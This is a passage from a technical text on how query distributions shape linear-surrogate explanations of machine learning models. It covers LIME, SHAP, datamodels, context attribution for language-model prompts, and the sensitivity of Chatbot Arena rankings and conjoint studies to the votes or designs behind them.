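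The default weights do little to keep the explanation local, which is their purpose. The default width is √(0.75d) for d features, so a case that differs in every bin still gets a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, compared with 1 for a case that matches in every bin. With ten features, weighting raises the chance that a given feature falls in the explained case's bin only from 25 to 26 percent. Two applicants in the same income bin will therefore get almost the same coefficient for income, even if they have nothing else in common.

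A narrower kernel makes the explanation more local, but all the coefficients shrink to zero as the kernel's width approaches zero. At intermediate widths, changing the width can flip a coefficient's sign, as Garreau and von Luxburg found with a model trained on wine data.

### The population behind the coefficients

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that LIME's sampling and weighting can be combined into a single sampling distribution. With enough queries and a suitably adjusted penalty, drawing queries with density q(z) and weighting them by π(z) gives the same line as drawing them with density proportional to π(z)q(z) and using no weights. LIME's coefficients are therefore the population coefficients β(P) of this combined distribution, apart from the penalty and sampling error.

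Suppose a model's output is x³ − x and an analyst wants to explain it at x = 0. If the queries are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best-fitting line has slope 3σ² − 1, which is −0.97 for σ = 0.1 and +2 for σ = 1. Neither slope means much unless the analyst also reports σ. Whoever chooses the queries can therefore skew the explanation.

The stability of an explanation also depends on whether the analyst samples a population directly or reweights samples from another one. For images, LIME greys out random patches, and with its default width an image missing 10 of 20 patches gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Most queries then have almost no effect on the fit, and the penalty pulls the coefficients toward zero. On 100 photographs, Tan and colleagues compared the 20 highest-ranked patches across repeated runs of LIME. Even with over 2,000 queries per run, two runs shared only about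 40 percent of all the patches that either picked. When they sampled directly from the distribution that combines LIME's random greying with its weights, 200 to 400 queries were enough for stable explanations.

### Fidelity on a stated distribution

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the explained model's outputs on a stated distribution. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the lack of it as

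D_μ(g, f) = E_μ[(g(X) − f(X))²],

where f is the model, g is the surrogate and μ is the distribution of inputs on which they are supposed to agree. This can differ from the distribution that supplied the queries for fitting g.

People often use the query distribution both to fit the explanation and to test it. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) averages LIME's R² on its own perturbed samples and treats a high value as evidence that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also measures fidelity on perturbed samples. Both papers also test stability under new random seeds, but this detects only sampling error.

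In his first experiment, Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 places where the network was almost undecided. He drew 3,000 queries around each place from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, as the surrogate. He then measured the disagreement between the surrogate and the network on 4,500 new queries. The last column of the table compares the surrogate with a constant prediction.

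| Distance from the explained point | Share of queries | Squared disagreement | Reduction compared with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 26% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 58% |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 79% |
| All queries | 100% | 0.054 | 74% |

At the explained points, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The overall figure is accurate, but it mostly reflects points far from the one being explained. The neighbourhood was very wide compared with the crescents, which are only about three units across, and queries from a narrower area would probably have given a better fit near the centre.

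Fidelity, which measures a surrogate's agreement with the model rather than its accuracy, can also fall when the population changes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted one linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts Californian house prices, restricting the training data to the middle 80 percent of incomes. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in that range and in the highest-income tenth, but only 0.29 in the lowest-income tenth. R² also drops when the network's outputs vary less, so the lower figure may exaggerate the extra disagreement. In the highest-income tenth, the surrogate predicted actual prices better than the network did, even though its fidelity was no higher than in the middle range.

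### Queries that no real case could match

Burger's second experiment used Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. He added normally distributed noise to five numerical features of 250 real people and checked whether the invented records were physically possible. With independent noise, 72.9 percent were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Someone who starts with zero for both has a 50 percent chance of going negative on each, so a 75 percent chance of at least one negative value. When the noise had the same correlations as the real data, 73.2 percent were impossible. Resampling from the 150 nearest real records produced no impossible records.

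The rate depends heavily on the features. On six Adult features, excluding capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampler broke a physical rule in only 0.2 percent of queries. But a separate check for unusual records flagged 35.9 percent of all the queries, compared with 10.1 percent of held-out real records.

Keeping the correlations between features produces fewer unusual combinations. In breast-cancer data, mean radius and mean perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. With independent noise, 66.4 percent of queries fell in regions with little real data, compared with 11.7 percent with correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both figures were about 7 percent.

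Burger points out that strange queries don't prove that a surrogate is inaccurate. Someone testing how a model handles odd inputs may want them, but they are harder to justify when the explanation is supposed to be about plausible applicants.

### Equal fidelity, different coefficients

The third experiment tested how much the coefficients depend on the queries. Burger trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the six Adult features and explained its predictions for 250 people, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data. For each person, he drew 1,500 queries from the 150 nearest training records and fitted LIME's weighted linear surrogate. He repeated this with a fresh draw, with some or all columns shuffled to break the links between features, and with LIME's own sampler. He measured each surrogate's error on the 50 nearest held-out records.

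| Queries | Top feature changed | Distance the coefficients moved | Held-out squared error | Error at the explained case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real nearby records | (reference) | (reference) | 0.0064 | 0.043 |
| Fresh draw of the same kind | 8.0% | 0.019 | 0.0064 | 0.044 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.052 | 0.0064 | 0.034 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.048 | 0.0066 | 0.034 |
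| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.060 | 0.0066 | 0.034 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.247 | 0.0172 | 0.089 |

Shuffling changed the top feature in 16 to 20 percent of cases, with almost no effect on held-out error. A fresh draw alone changed it in 8 percent of cases, so shuffling accounts for perhaps 8 to 12 percentage points.

The result for LIME's sampler is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Burger cautions that this sampler differs from the others in several ways at once, including how widely it spreads the queries and which population they come from, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the result. The test also favours surrogates fitted to nearby real records, because it measures error on such records. That is appropriate for explaining plausible cases, but it might not be for explaining hypothetical changes to someone's file.

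A little algebra shows why fidelity says so little about coefficients. Let b* be the coefficients of the line that best fits the model on μ. Any other line b that uses the same inputs has

D_μ(b) = D_μ(b*) + (b − b*)ᵀE_μ[XXᵀ](b − b*).

Lines with the same value of the last term have equal fidelity, and their coefficients form an ellipsoid around b*. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the inputs barely vary, so lines at opposite ends can have very different coefficients. The last term can also be small compared with D_μ(b*), the error of the best line. If the inputs were uncorrelated with variance 1, moving the coefficients a distance of 0.05 from b* would add only 0.0025 to the squared error. Inputs vary less among near neighbours, so the true effect of shuffling was probably smaller.

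Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) give an extreme example in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*. Two inputs are always equal, the model uses only the second, and the surrogate uses only the first. The surrogate has perfect fidelity but attributes the predictions to the wrong input. Suppose the model and surrogate each predict "yes" when the input they use is positive. If the inputs become independent and each is positive half the time, the two will agree in only half of cases.

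### Sampling from realistic neighbours

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants of LIME meant to improve its fidelity and stability. A common approach is to choose better queries, and *ABLE* (2025) notes that the quality of the fitted line depends heavily on them.

In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) compared LIME's altered messages with nearby training messages for 717 test cases from the atheism and Christianity data. With samples of 20 or more, a statistical test distinguished the altered messages from the training messages in every case. Rahnama and Boström suggested drawing queries from real neighbours instead.

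In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compared LIME with two methods that use realistic neighbours. On medical-expenditure data, the average error at the explained case was 0.158 for LIME and 0.063 for MAPLE, which selects neighbours from the training set. On film reviews, it was 0.079 for LIME and 0.029 for MeLIME, which generates its own. The signs of their coefficients were no more consistent than LIME's. On a small dataset of iris flowers, sign agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.65 for LIME, 0.63 for MeLIME and 0.46 for MAPLE. Learning to generate realistic neighbours can take a lot of computation, and the generators did not work well with the categorical features in the medical data.

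A less obvious drawback of realistic neighbours is that the surrogate, like any line fitted to real data, can give weight to an input the model never uses. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's independent sampling gives such inputs a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. An analyst therefore has to choose between testing the model on unrealistic cases and being unable to tell correlated inputs apart. Some unrealistic cases seem worth accepting when the aim is to find out which inputs a model uses, provided the cases are possible. Real neighbours are better for predicting what the model will do with next year's applicants.

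### Rewriting text instead of deleting words

With text, LIME deletes random words, which often leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to fill the gaps. For each explanation, the model writes 20 fluent variants, keeping a specified set of words unchanged in each. Half of the variants are meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to change it. The method then fits a weighted linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words were kept.

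The test used 150 sentences and measured how often a word that people had marked as important ranked above one they had not marked. Random ranking would give 0.5.

| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Grammar | 0.255 | 0.598 | 0.540 |

Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the classifier's internals, scored higher than LIME-LLM on a measure that rewards precision (0.483 against 0.425 for sentiment), because LIME-LLM rewrites whole phrases, which spreads the credit over more words. LIME-LLM also takes about 23 seconds and 2,650 tokens (word fragments that the language model reads or writes) per sentence.

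These scores measure agreement with people, not fidelity to the classifier. If a classifier relies on "Posting", a faithful explanation should disagree with human annotators. Mihaila and colleagues used only correctly classified sentences, but a classifier can be right for bad reasons. Their method also replaces words that seem likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and they refined its instructions using examples of important words. Both choices could increase agreement with people regardless of what the classifier does. Reversing LIME's ranking would raise its result from 0.255 to 0.745, which suggests a systematic problem with the direction of its scores, beyond any noise from broken sentences.

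### Surrogates built for the worst shift

Lakkaraju and colleagues changed the fitting instead of the queries' realism. Their method, ROPE, chooses the surrogate g that minimises

E_P[max over δ in Δ of ℓ(g(X + δ), f(X + δ))],

where ℓ is a measure of disagreement and Δ is a set of small moves, mostly in a few inputs at a time. At each training step, the algorithm estimates which move would hurt the surrogate most and then improves the surrogate there. In the Wasserstein ball of Blanchet and colleagues, the outcome stayed fixed when the inputs moved. Here the analyst can query the model again at X + δ, so the method guards against a true covariate shift.

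This puts some limits on the coefficients. If ℓ is the absolute difference and the quantity above is at most ε, then when any single input moves by an allowed amount, the resulting changes in the surrogate and the model differ by at most 2ε on average. A surrogate that uses the wrong one of two equal inputs would fail this test, because moving one input alone would change the surrogate and the model by different amounts.

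The researchers fitted surrogates to a neural network's predictions in one state, school district or county and tested them in another. The table shows the share of cases in which the surrogate and the network agreed, in the original place and in the new one. The LIME entry combines explanations of several representative cases.

| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
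| One robust logistic regression | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Several robust logistic regressions | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.76 |

The single robust surrogate lost very little fidelity when the data shifted, but its fidelity was lower to begin with, and after the shift it was no better than LIME on any of the three datasets. Using several robust surrogates gave a real improvement but made the explanation longer. In a separate test, the explained model was itself a logistic regression on the bail data, so the correct coefficients were known. When the surrogates were fitted to the other state's data, the single robust regression's coefficients were a distance of 2.69 from the correct ones, compared with 4.37 for LIME's.

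Dhurandhar and colleagues later objected that this kind of training can be slow and unstable, and that the method seems suited mainly to tabular data. Their alternative, LINEX, resamples the queries around a case into two sets and fits a line that both sets have to support. When the features are independent, each coefficient is whichever of the two sets' values is closer to zero if they have the same sign, and zero if they don't. This resembles the maximin slope for two groups.

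On the iris data with random queries, LINEX reduced the average difference between neighbouring cases' coefficients from 0.319 to 0.044, with about the same error as LIME. But on images of clothing, its error was 0.100, compared with 0.001 for MeLIME. The two sets of queries come from the same neighbourhood, so they differ only by chance. Agreement between them protects against an unlucky draw, but not against a neighbourhood that represents the wrong population.

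In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) used differences between distributions to train the model itself toward more consistent explanations. They report more robust explanations and predictions on both images and scientific tabular data. Because the method changes training, it is available to a developer but not to an auditor who has to explain a finished model.

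## Linear explanations that switch parts on and off

LIME explains a classifier's verdict on a message by deleting random words and fitting a line to the outputs. Researchers use the same design for features of a loan file, passages in a language model's prompt and images in a training set. The analyst:

1. Gives each part a variable zⱼ, which is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Chooses many combinations of parts and records the model's output f(z) for each one.
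3. Fits a line to the outputs and reports the coefficients as the importance of the parts.

The rule for choosing combinations is the query distribution, so the coefficients depend on it.

### What a coefficient measures

Suppose each part is present independently with probability p. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Datamodel-Based Column Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, give a short proof that the population coefficient of part j is

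bⱼ = E[f(z) | zⱼ = 1] − E[f(z) | zⱼ = 0].

Since the parts are independent, bⱼ is Cov(zⱼ, f)/Var(zⱼ). The variance is p(1−p) and the covariance is p(1−p) times the difference above, so bⱼ equals that difference. Independence also means the other parts have the same distribution in both averages, so bⱼ is the average effect of adding part j when each of the others is present with probability p.

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, reach the same result through game theory and let each part have its own probability of being on. A part's coefficient is then the slope of the average output with respect to that part's probability.

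Take a model in which parts 1 and 2 are redundant:

f = 0.3·z₃ + 0.7·(z₁ or z₂).

Its average output is 0.3p₃ + 0.7(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂), so part 1 has the coefficient 0.7(1−p₂), part 2 has 0.7(1−p₁) and part 3 has 0.3. With the same p for every part, this gives:

| p | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Variance the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 73% |
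| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 69% |

At p = 0.5 the redundant parts, 1 and 2, rank above part 3. The ranking reverses at p = 4/7, and by p = 0.9 they rank far below part 3, because part 2 is usually on already and adding part 1 seldom helps. The model never changes, so this is pure covariate shift, and it moves the coefficients only because the effects of parts 1 and 2 aren't additive. The quality of the fit doesn't help us choose between the last two rankings.

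Which p is better depends on what the reader wants to predict. When all the parts are present, deleting part 1 changes nothing, but deleting parts 1 and 2 together lowers the output by 0.7. The line for p = 0.9 predicts a drop of 0.07 for the single deletion and 0.14 for the pair. The line for p = 0.5 predicts 0.35 and 0.70, so it is right about the pair but further off on the single deletion.

Li and colleagues want a vehicle's controller to plan with only K of its M recorded stretches of driving. They set p = K/M so that a typical training combination is about as large as the final selection. With 1,185 recorded stretches, their method did better at K = 60 and K = 90 than two methods that select by similarity, but one of those two did better at K = 30.

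### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. It is the average effect of adding a part when all combinations of the other parts are equally likely, which is the case p = 0.5. An unweighted least-squares fit to all combinations therefore gives Banzhaf values, a result that Marichal and Mathonet credit to Hammer and Holzman.

The Shapley value of part j is instead the average rise in the output from adding part j, when the parts are added one at a time in a random order. The number of parts added before part j is equally likely to be anything from 0 to d − 1, where d is the total number of parts. So the Shapley value equals the average of bⱼ over all p from 0 to 1.

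In the three-part example, the average of 0.7(1−p) is 0.35, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values agree. They differ when more parts are redundant. If any one of ten identical passages is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, each passage has a Shapley value of 0.1 but a Banzhaf value of (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with everything present and with nothing present, which is 1 here, whereas the ten Banzhaf values add up to about 0.02.

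KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, obtains Shapley values from a regression. It forces the line to match the model exactly when every part is absent and when every part is present. Any other combination, with s of the d parts present, gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With ten parts, a combination containing one part has 70 times the weight of a combination containing five.

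These weights work because of how they compare any two parts, j and k. Only combinations that contain one of them and not the other can separate their coefficients. There are C(d−2, s−1) combinations of size s that contain j but not k, and multiplying this number by the weight gives 1/d for every s. All sizes therefore count equally in the difference between the two coefficients, as they do in the difference between two Shapley values. Matching the model at both extremes then fixes the total. (Charnes and colleagues had already derived Shapley values from a constrained, weighted least-squares problem, according to Marichal and Mathonet.)

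Shapley values average over p rather than removing the dependence on it, and their averaging convention suits some uses better than others. Someone about to delete one passage from a full prompt needs the effect at p close to 1. A redundant passage has no effect there, so its Shapley value will overstate the effect of deleting it.

### What "absent" means

An analyst can remove a sentence from a prompt by deleting it, but most credit models need a value for income. SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, replaces absent features with values from a background sample of other cases and averages the model's outputs over that sample.

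The choice of background matters even if the model is exactly linear. Suppose a risk score is 0.8u, where u is the fraction of a credit limit in use, and an applicant has u = 0.6. Against a background of applicants who average 0.5, the attribution to u is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.08. Against a background that averages 0.75, it is −0.12. The attribution changes sign under this covariate shift, even though the regression coefficient is 0.8 in both populations.

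In a model whose features don't interact, the inclusion probability has no effect. An analyst can therefore keep the weighting of feature combinations fixed and still get a different explanation by changing the background sample, as in Woźnica and colleagues' loan example. SHAP values are hard to interpret unless the analyst also describes that sample.

### Regressing predictions on the training data

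*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) applies the on-off design to training examples. A datamodel takes a list of the training images a network had seen and predicts how the network would handle one particular test image.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image, they recorded every network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. They then regressed the margins on 50,000 on-off variables, one for each training image, showing whether the network had trained on it. The regression used a lasso penalty. Without the penalty, a regression fitted to 300,000 networks predicted margins less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

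On new random halves, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. The actual margins were averages over 100 networks trained on the same half, so this figure leaves out the randomness of training. It also pools all the test images, so some of the correlation must come from certain images being easier than others. However, the relationship also looked linear when Ilyas and colleagues plotted some images separately.

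New random halves of the training set are the easiest test because they come from the query distribution. Removing chosen images from the full training set is a harder test. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, retrained, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed images' coefficients. The correlation was 0.90 for a set of satellite images and 0.96 for CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 coefficients came from networks trained on only half the data. The researchers say they have very little justification for why a linear model should capture so much of the training process.

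They also used the coefficients to find small sets of training images that determine a prediction, much as influence scores are used to find the observations that determine a regression coefficient. For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5 percent) would make the average network misclassify the image. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed the misclassification for over 90 percent of the 300 test images.

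### How the subsampling fraction changes a datamodel

The share of the training set in each random subset, α, plays the role of p. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If α is close to 1, every subset contains many similar planes, so no single one makes much difference. If α is small, some subsets contain hardly any planes, so the regression can detect the group's effect and divide it among the members. When the model's output on an unusual photograph depends on just two or three training images, α needs to be large. With a small α, those images rarely appear together, and variation from larger groups hides their effect.

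If any one of ten near-duplicates is enough to raise an output from 0 to 1, the formula for redundant parts gives each a coefficient of (1−α)⁹. The coefficient is 0.39 at α = 0.1 but 0.002 at α = 0.5, which is so small that a lasso would probably set it to zero. In one published example, a datamodel with α = 0.1 did find a set of near-duplicates that the α = 0.5 version missed. But the larger coefficients overstate the effect of removing all ten duplicates, predicting that the output would fall by 3.9 when it can fall only by 1.

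Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where the model being trained was itself a linear regression, on 125 cases with 150 yes-or-no features. They fitted datamodels at many values of α and used each to predict the effect of removing every case with a given feature. Small values of α worked best for features that half the cases shared, and large values for features that only a tenth had. On the real images, too, each α predicted some removals better than others. It seems sensible to fit several datamodels and trust the coefficients on which they agree, or to choose α by testing on removals like the ones that matter.

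### From small models to large ones

Training thousands of large language models on random subsets would cost far too much, so developers study small models and assume that large ones respond to data in the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this assumption by training language models of several sizes on ten training sets. The researchers checked whether the training sets that produced a low loss (prediction error) for a small model also did so for a model with 760 million parameters.

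The small models' losses were generally highly correlated with the large model's across training sets, even for a model with 57 million parameters that took 1/175 as much computation to train. The correlation could be high even when the small model's answers were no better than guesses. The smallest model, with 40 million parameters and 1/370 as much computation, still predicted the large model's losses well on four of the six test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. Ranking ten training sets as different as Wikipedia and filtered web text is also easier than ranking the effects of individual documents.

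To study individual training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues used image classifiers and TRAK, a method that approximates datamodel coefficients without retraining the model thousands of times. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets of the training data. On ImageNet, coefficients from the largest network scored 0.21 at predicting that network's own outputs, and coefficients from networks up to 1,000 times smaller scored at least 0.19.

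The small networks were nearly as good a guide as the large one, but all of them were poor. Khaddaj and colleagues blame the low scores on current estimation methods and on randomness in training, and they warn that better methods might not carry over between small and large networks in the same way.

### Which passages led to an answer

Context attribution applies the on-off design to a prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain a language model's response as follows:

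1. Split the documents in the prompt into sentences.
2. Delete a random subset, with every subset equally likely, so that each sentence stays with probability 0.5.
3. Calculate the probability q that the model would now give its original response, and convert it to ln(q/(1−q)), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. Repeat, fit a lasso regression to the results, and use the coefficients as scores.

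Usually only a few sentences in a prompt matter, so the lasso needs few random deletions. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. A linear model fitted well because two sentences accounted for most of the response and their effects were roughly additive. The method can also help find malicious instructions, which got the highest score more than 95 percent of the time when Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid them in a prompt.

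*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested ContextCite on three tasks with three language models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B). ContextCite's linear datamodeling scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, far above the 0.21 for training data. Part of the gap is probably because deleting a sentence and querying a fixed model again involves no retraining noise.

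They also tested *AttriBoT* (2024), which approximates leave-one-out scores. A leave-one-out score is the effect of deleting one passage from the full prompt, which corresponds to p close to 1. The table compares the two methods on Qwen3-8B. The last two columns show how much the response's log-probability falls after deleting each method's top-ranked passage.

| Task | Score, ContextCite | Score, AttriBoT | Fall, ContextCite | Fall, AttriBoT |
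|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (questions) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61.7 | 99.8 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 45.2 | 92.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 51.9 | 104.9 |

ContextCite is slightly better at predicting the effects of random deletions, and AttriBoT is much better at finding the one passage whose removal matters most. As Trinh and colleagues point out, each method does better on the measure that uses the same kind of deletion as the method itself. AttriBoT's advantage did not hold on Llama 3 8B, where ContextCite's top passage mattered at least as much as AttriBoT's in all three tasks. Exact leave-one-out scores would not allow this, so AttriBoT's approximations must have made it less accurate there.

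Newer methods are mostly designed to reduce computation or reliance on a linear model. With linear surrogates, a new one has to be fitted for each response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids this by learning to score passages from the model's attention weights. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a nonlinear surrogate for models that return only text, without the probabilities that ContextCite needs.

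Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values with a guaranteed bound on the error. The number of model evaluations needed to get within ε grows only slightly faster than 1/ε and does not depend on the length of the prompt. The guarantee assumes that the joint effects of groups of tokens shrink quickly as the groups get larger, and experiments on a small Llama model were consistent with this. The guarantee covers how accurately the method estimates the effect of each deletion, and for a redundant passage the accurate value is still zero.

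### Repeated passages and prior knowledge

Prompts often contain the same facts more than once, because a search returns several articles that state them. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that a fact shouldn't get extra credit for being repeated. They score each passage by how much information it adds about the output once the rest of the prompt is known. In their example, two people give a traveller the same correct directions, and the first is supposed to get the credit and the second almost none. But by their theorem, exact duplicates both score zero, so deleting every passage that scores zero would remove the directions altogether.

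Training can also make a passage redundant. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked questions with passages from those documents in the prompt. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of the disagreement may come from random deletions or from other effects of fine-tuning. Still, the scores of the three methods based on the response's probability shifted downward, as one would expect if the model no longer needed the passages.

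In the three-part example, this is like fixing part 2 as always present. The coefficient of part 1 falls to zero at every p and stays there under any query distribution, because deleting a passage doesn't remove the model's memory of it.

Trinh and colleagues call the lower scores unfaithful because the passage supports the answer as well as it did before. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define attribution by what caused the response, so by their definition a low score is correct. The disagreement matters most to someone checking citations, who could mistake a low score for a lack of evidence. The scores can't be used to tell whether a passage lacks evidence or the model already knew its content. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the four methods to guess whether the model had learned a passage's content in training, the best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for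 random guessing.

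## Regression summaries of language models: rankings, choices and trends

Regressions also summarise whole language models. Leaderboards rank models by scores fitted to people's votes. Choice experiments estimate how much each attribute of an option affects a person's or a model's decision. Forecasters fit a line to past progress and extend it into the future. People act on all these summaries, and each one depends on the votes, options or tasks it was fitted to.

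### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two language models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking players by their matches. It gives each model i a score θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.4 means about 60 percent.

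This is a logistic regression in which the outcome is 1 if the first model wins and 0 if it loses. Each model has an input that is +1 if it is the first model in the match, −1 if it is the second and 0 if it isn't playing. The coefficients are the models' scores, fitted to make the actual votes as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the site fixes one model's score as a reference. The site counts each win or loss as two matches with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss.

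The source distribution is the votes that visitors cast in some period, on prompts they chose and pairs of models the site offered. A different mix of pairs can change the ranking if the formula doesn't fit every pair. Suppose model A beats B in 60 percent of votes, B beats C in 80 percent, and A beats C in 75 percent. No three scores can reproduce all these rates. If the site mostly pairs A with B, A gets a higher score than B. If it pairs each of them only with C, B gets the higher score because it does better against C. This change in the mix of pairs is covariate shift, and it affects the ranking because the regression is misspecified.

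A different mix of prompts can also change the ranking. Suppose A beats B on 60 percent of coding prompts but only 45 percent of other prompts. A then ranks above B if more than a third of the prompts are about coding. The change is a conditional shift because the regression's inputs don't include the prompt. Someone who saw only the match results couldn't detect it.

### Two votes that changed the leader

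Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They adapted the influence scores of Broderick and colleagues to logistic regression and refitted the ranking without those votes to confirm each result. Dropping two of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena (0.003 percent) changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview.

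OpenAI released these two versions in January 2024 and November 2023, so the result doesn't help in choosing a model today, but it is still a useful test of the ranking method.

Both dropped votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. As in least squares, a vote with a larger residual has more influence. A model's residual is −0.5 when it loses to an equal and −0.95 when it loses to a model it should beat 95 percent of the time. When Huang and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.1, judge the same answers, it labeled both votes atypical.

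The two leading models were almost tied. When the researchers dropped a random 1 percent of the votes, the top model changed in 23 of 100 trials. Dropping that share of a sample at random typically moves an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error, so the gap between the leaders was probably less than a tenth of its standard error. The votes therefore gave almost no evidence about which model was better, even before anyone searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking.

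The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, also publishes a ranking that takes sampling error into account. It places one model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place. Changing the group in first place took more votes on most platforms, but usually still a small share:

| Platform and judges | Votes | Dropped to change the top model | Dropped to change the group in first place |
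|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena, people | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena, people | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena, people | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, people | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged the answers and its 80 questions were designed to separate models by skills such as mathematics and reasoning. Users of the other platforms write their own prompts, which can be subjective, such as requests for film recommendations.

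The number of models may matter as much. MT-bench compares only six, so its top two are less likely to be nearly tied. The researchers also ranked basketball teams, and dropping 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. Basketball games are decided by score, not by votes, so close competition can make a ranking fragile even if the judging is perfect. Better prompts and judges, which the researchers recommend, would reduce noise but could not separate two models that are equally good.

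### Choices between invented candidates

A leaderboard compares whole models, whereas a conjoint experiment is designed to identify which attributes of an option influence people's choices. Researchers show people pairs of invented options, such as two political candidates with randomly chosen ages, parties and policies, and ask which they prefer. They then regress the choice, coded as 1 or 0, on the attributes.

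The usual summary is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the effect of changing one attribute, averaged over the others. For a candidate's gender,

AMCE = Σ_z Pr(z) · [P(chosen | woman, z) − P(chosen | man, z)],

where z is a combination of all the other attributes, including the opponent's. If the researchers draw every attribute independently, the regression coefficient estimates the AMCE, just as a coefficient in an on-off design gives the average effect of adding a part. The probabilities Pr(z) come from the researchers' design, which therefore affects the answer.

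*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. In 88 percent of them, all combinations of attribute values were equally likely. Fewer than 4 percent gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the distribution they used.

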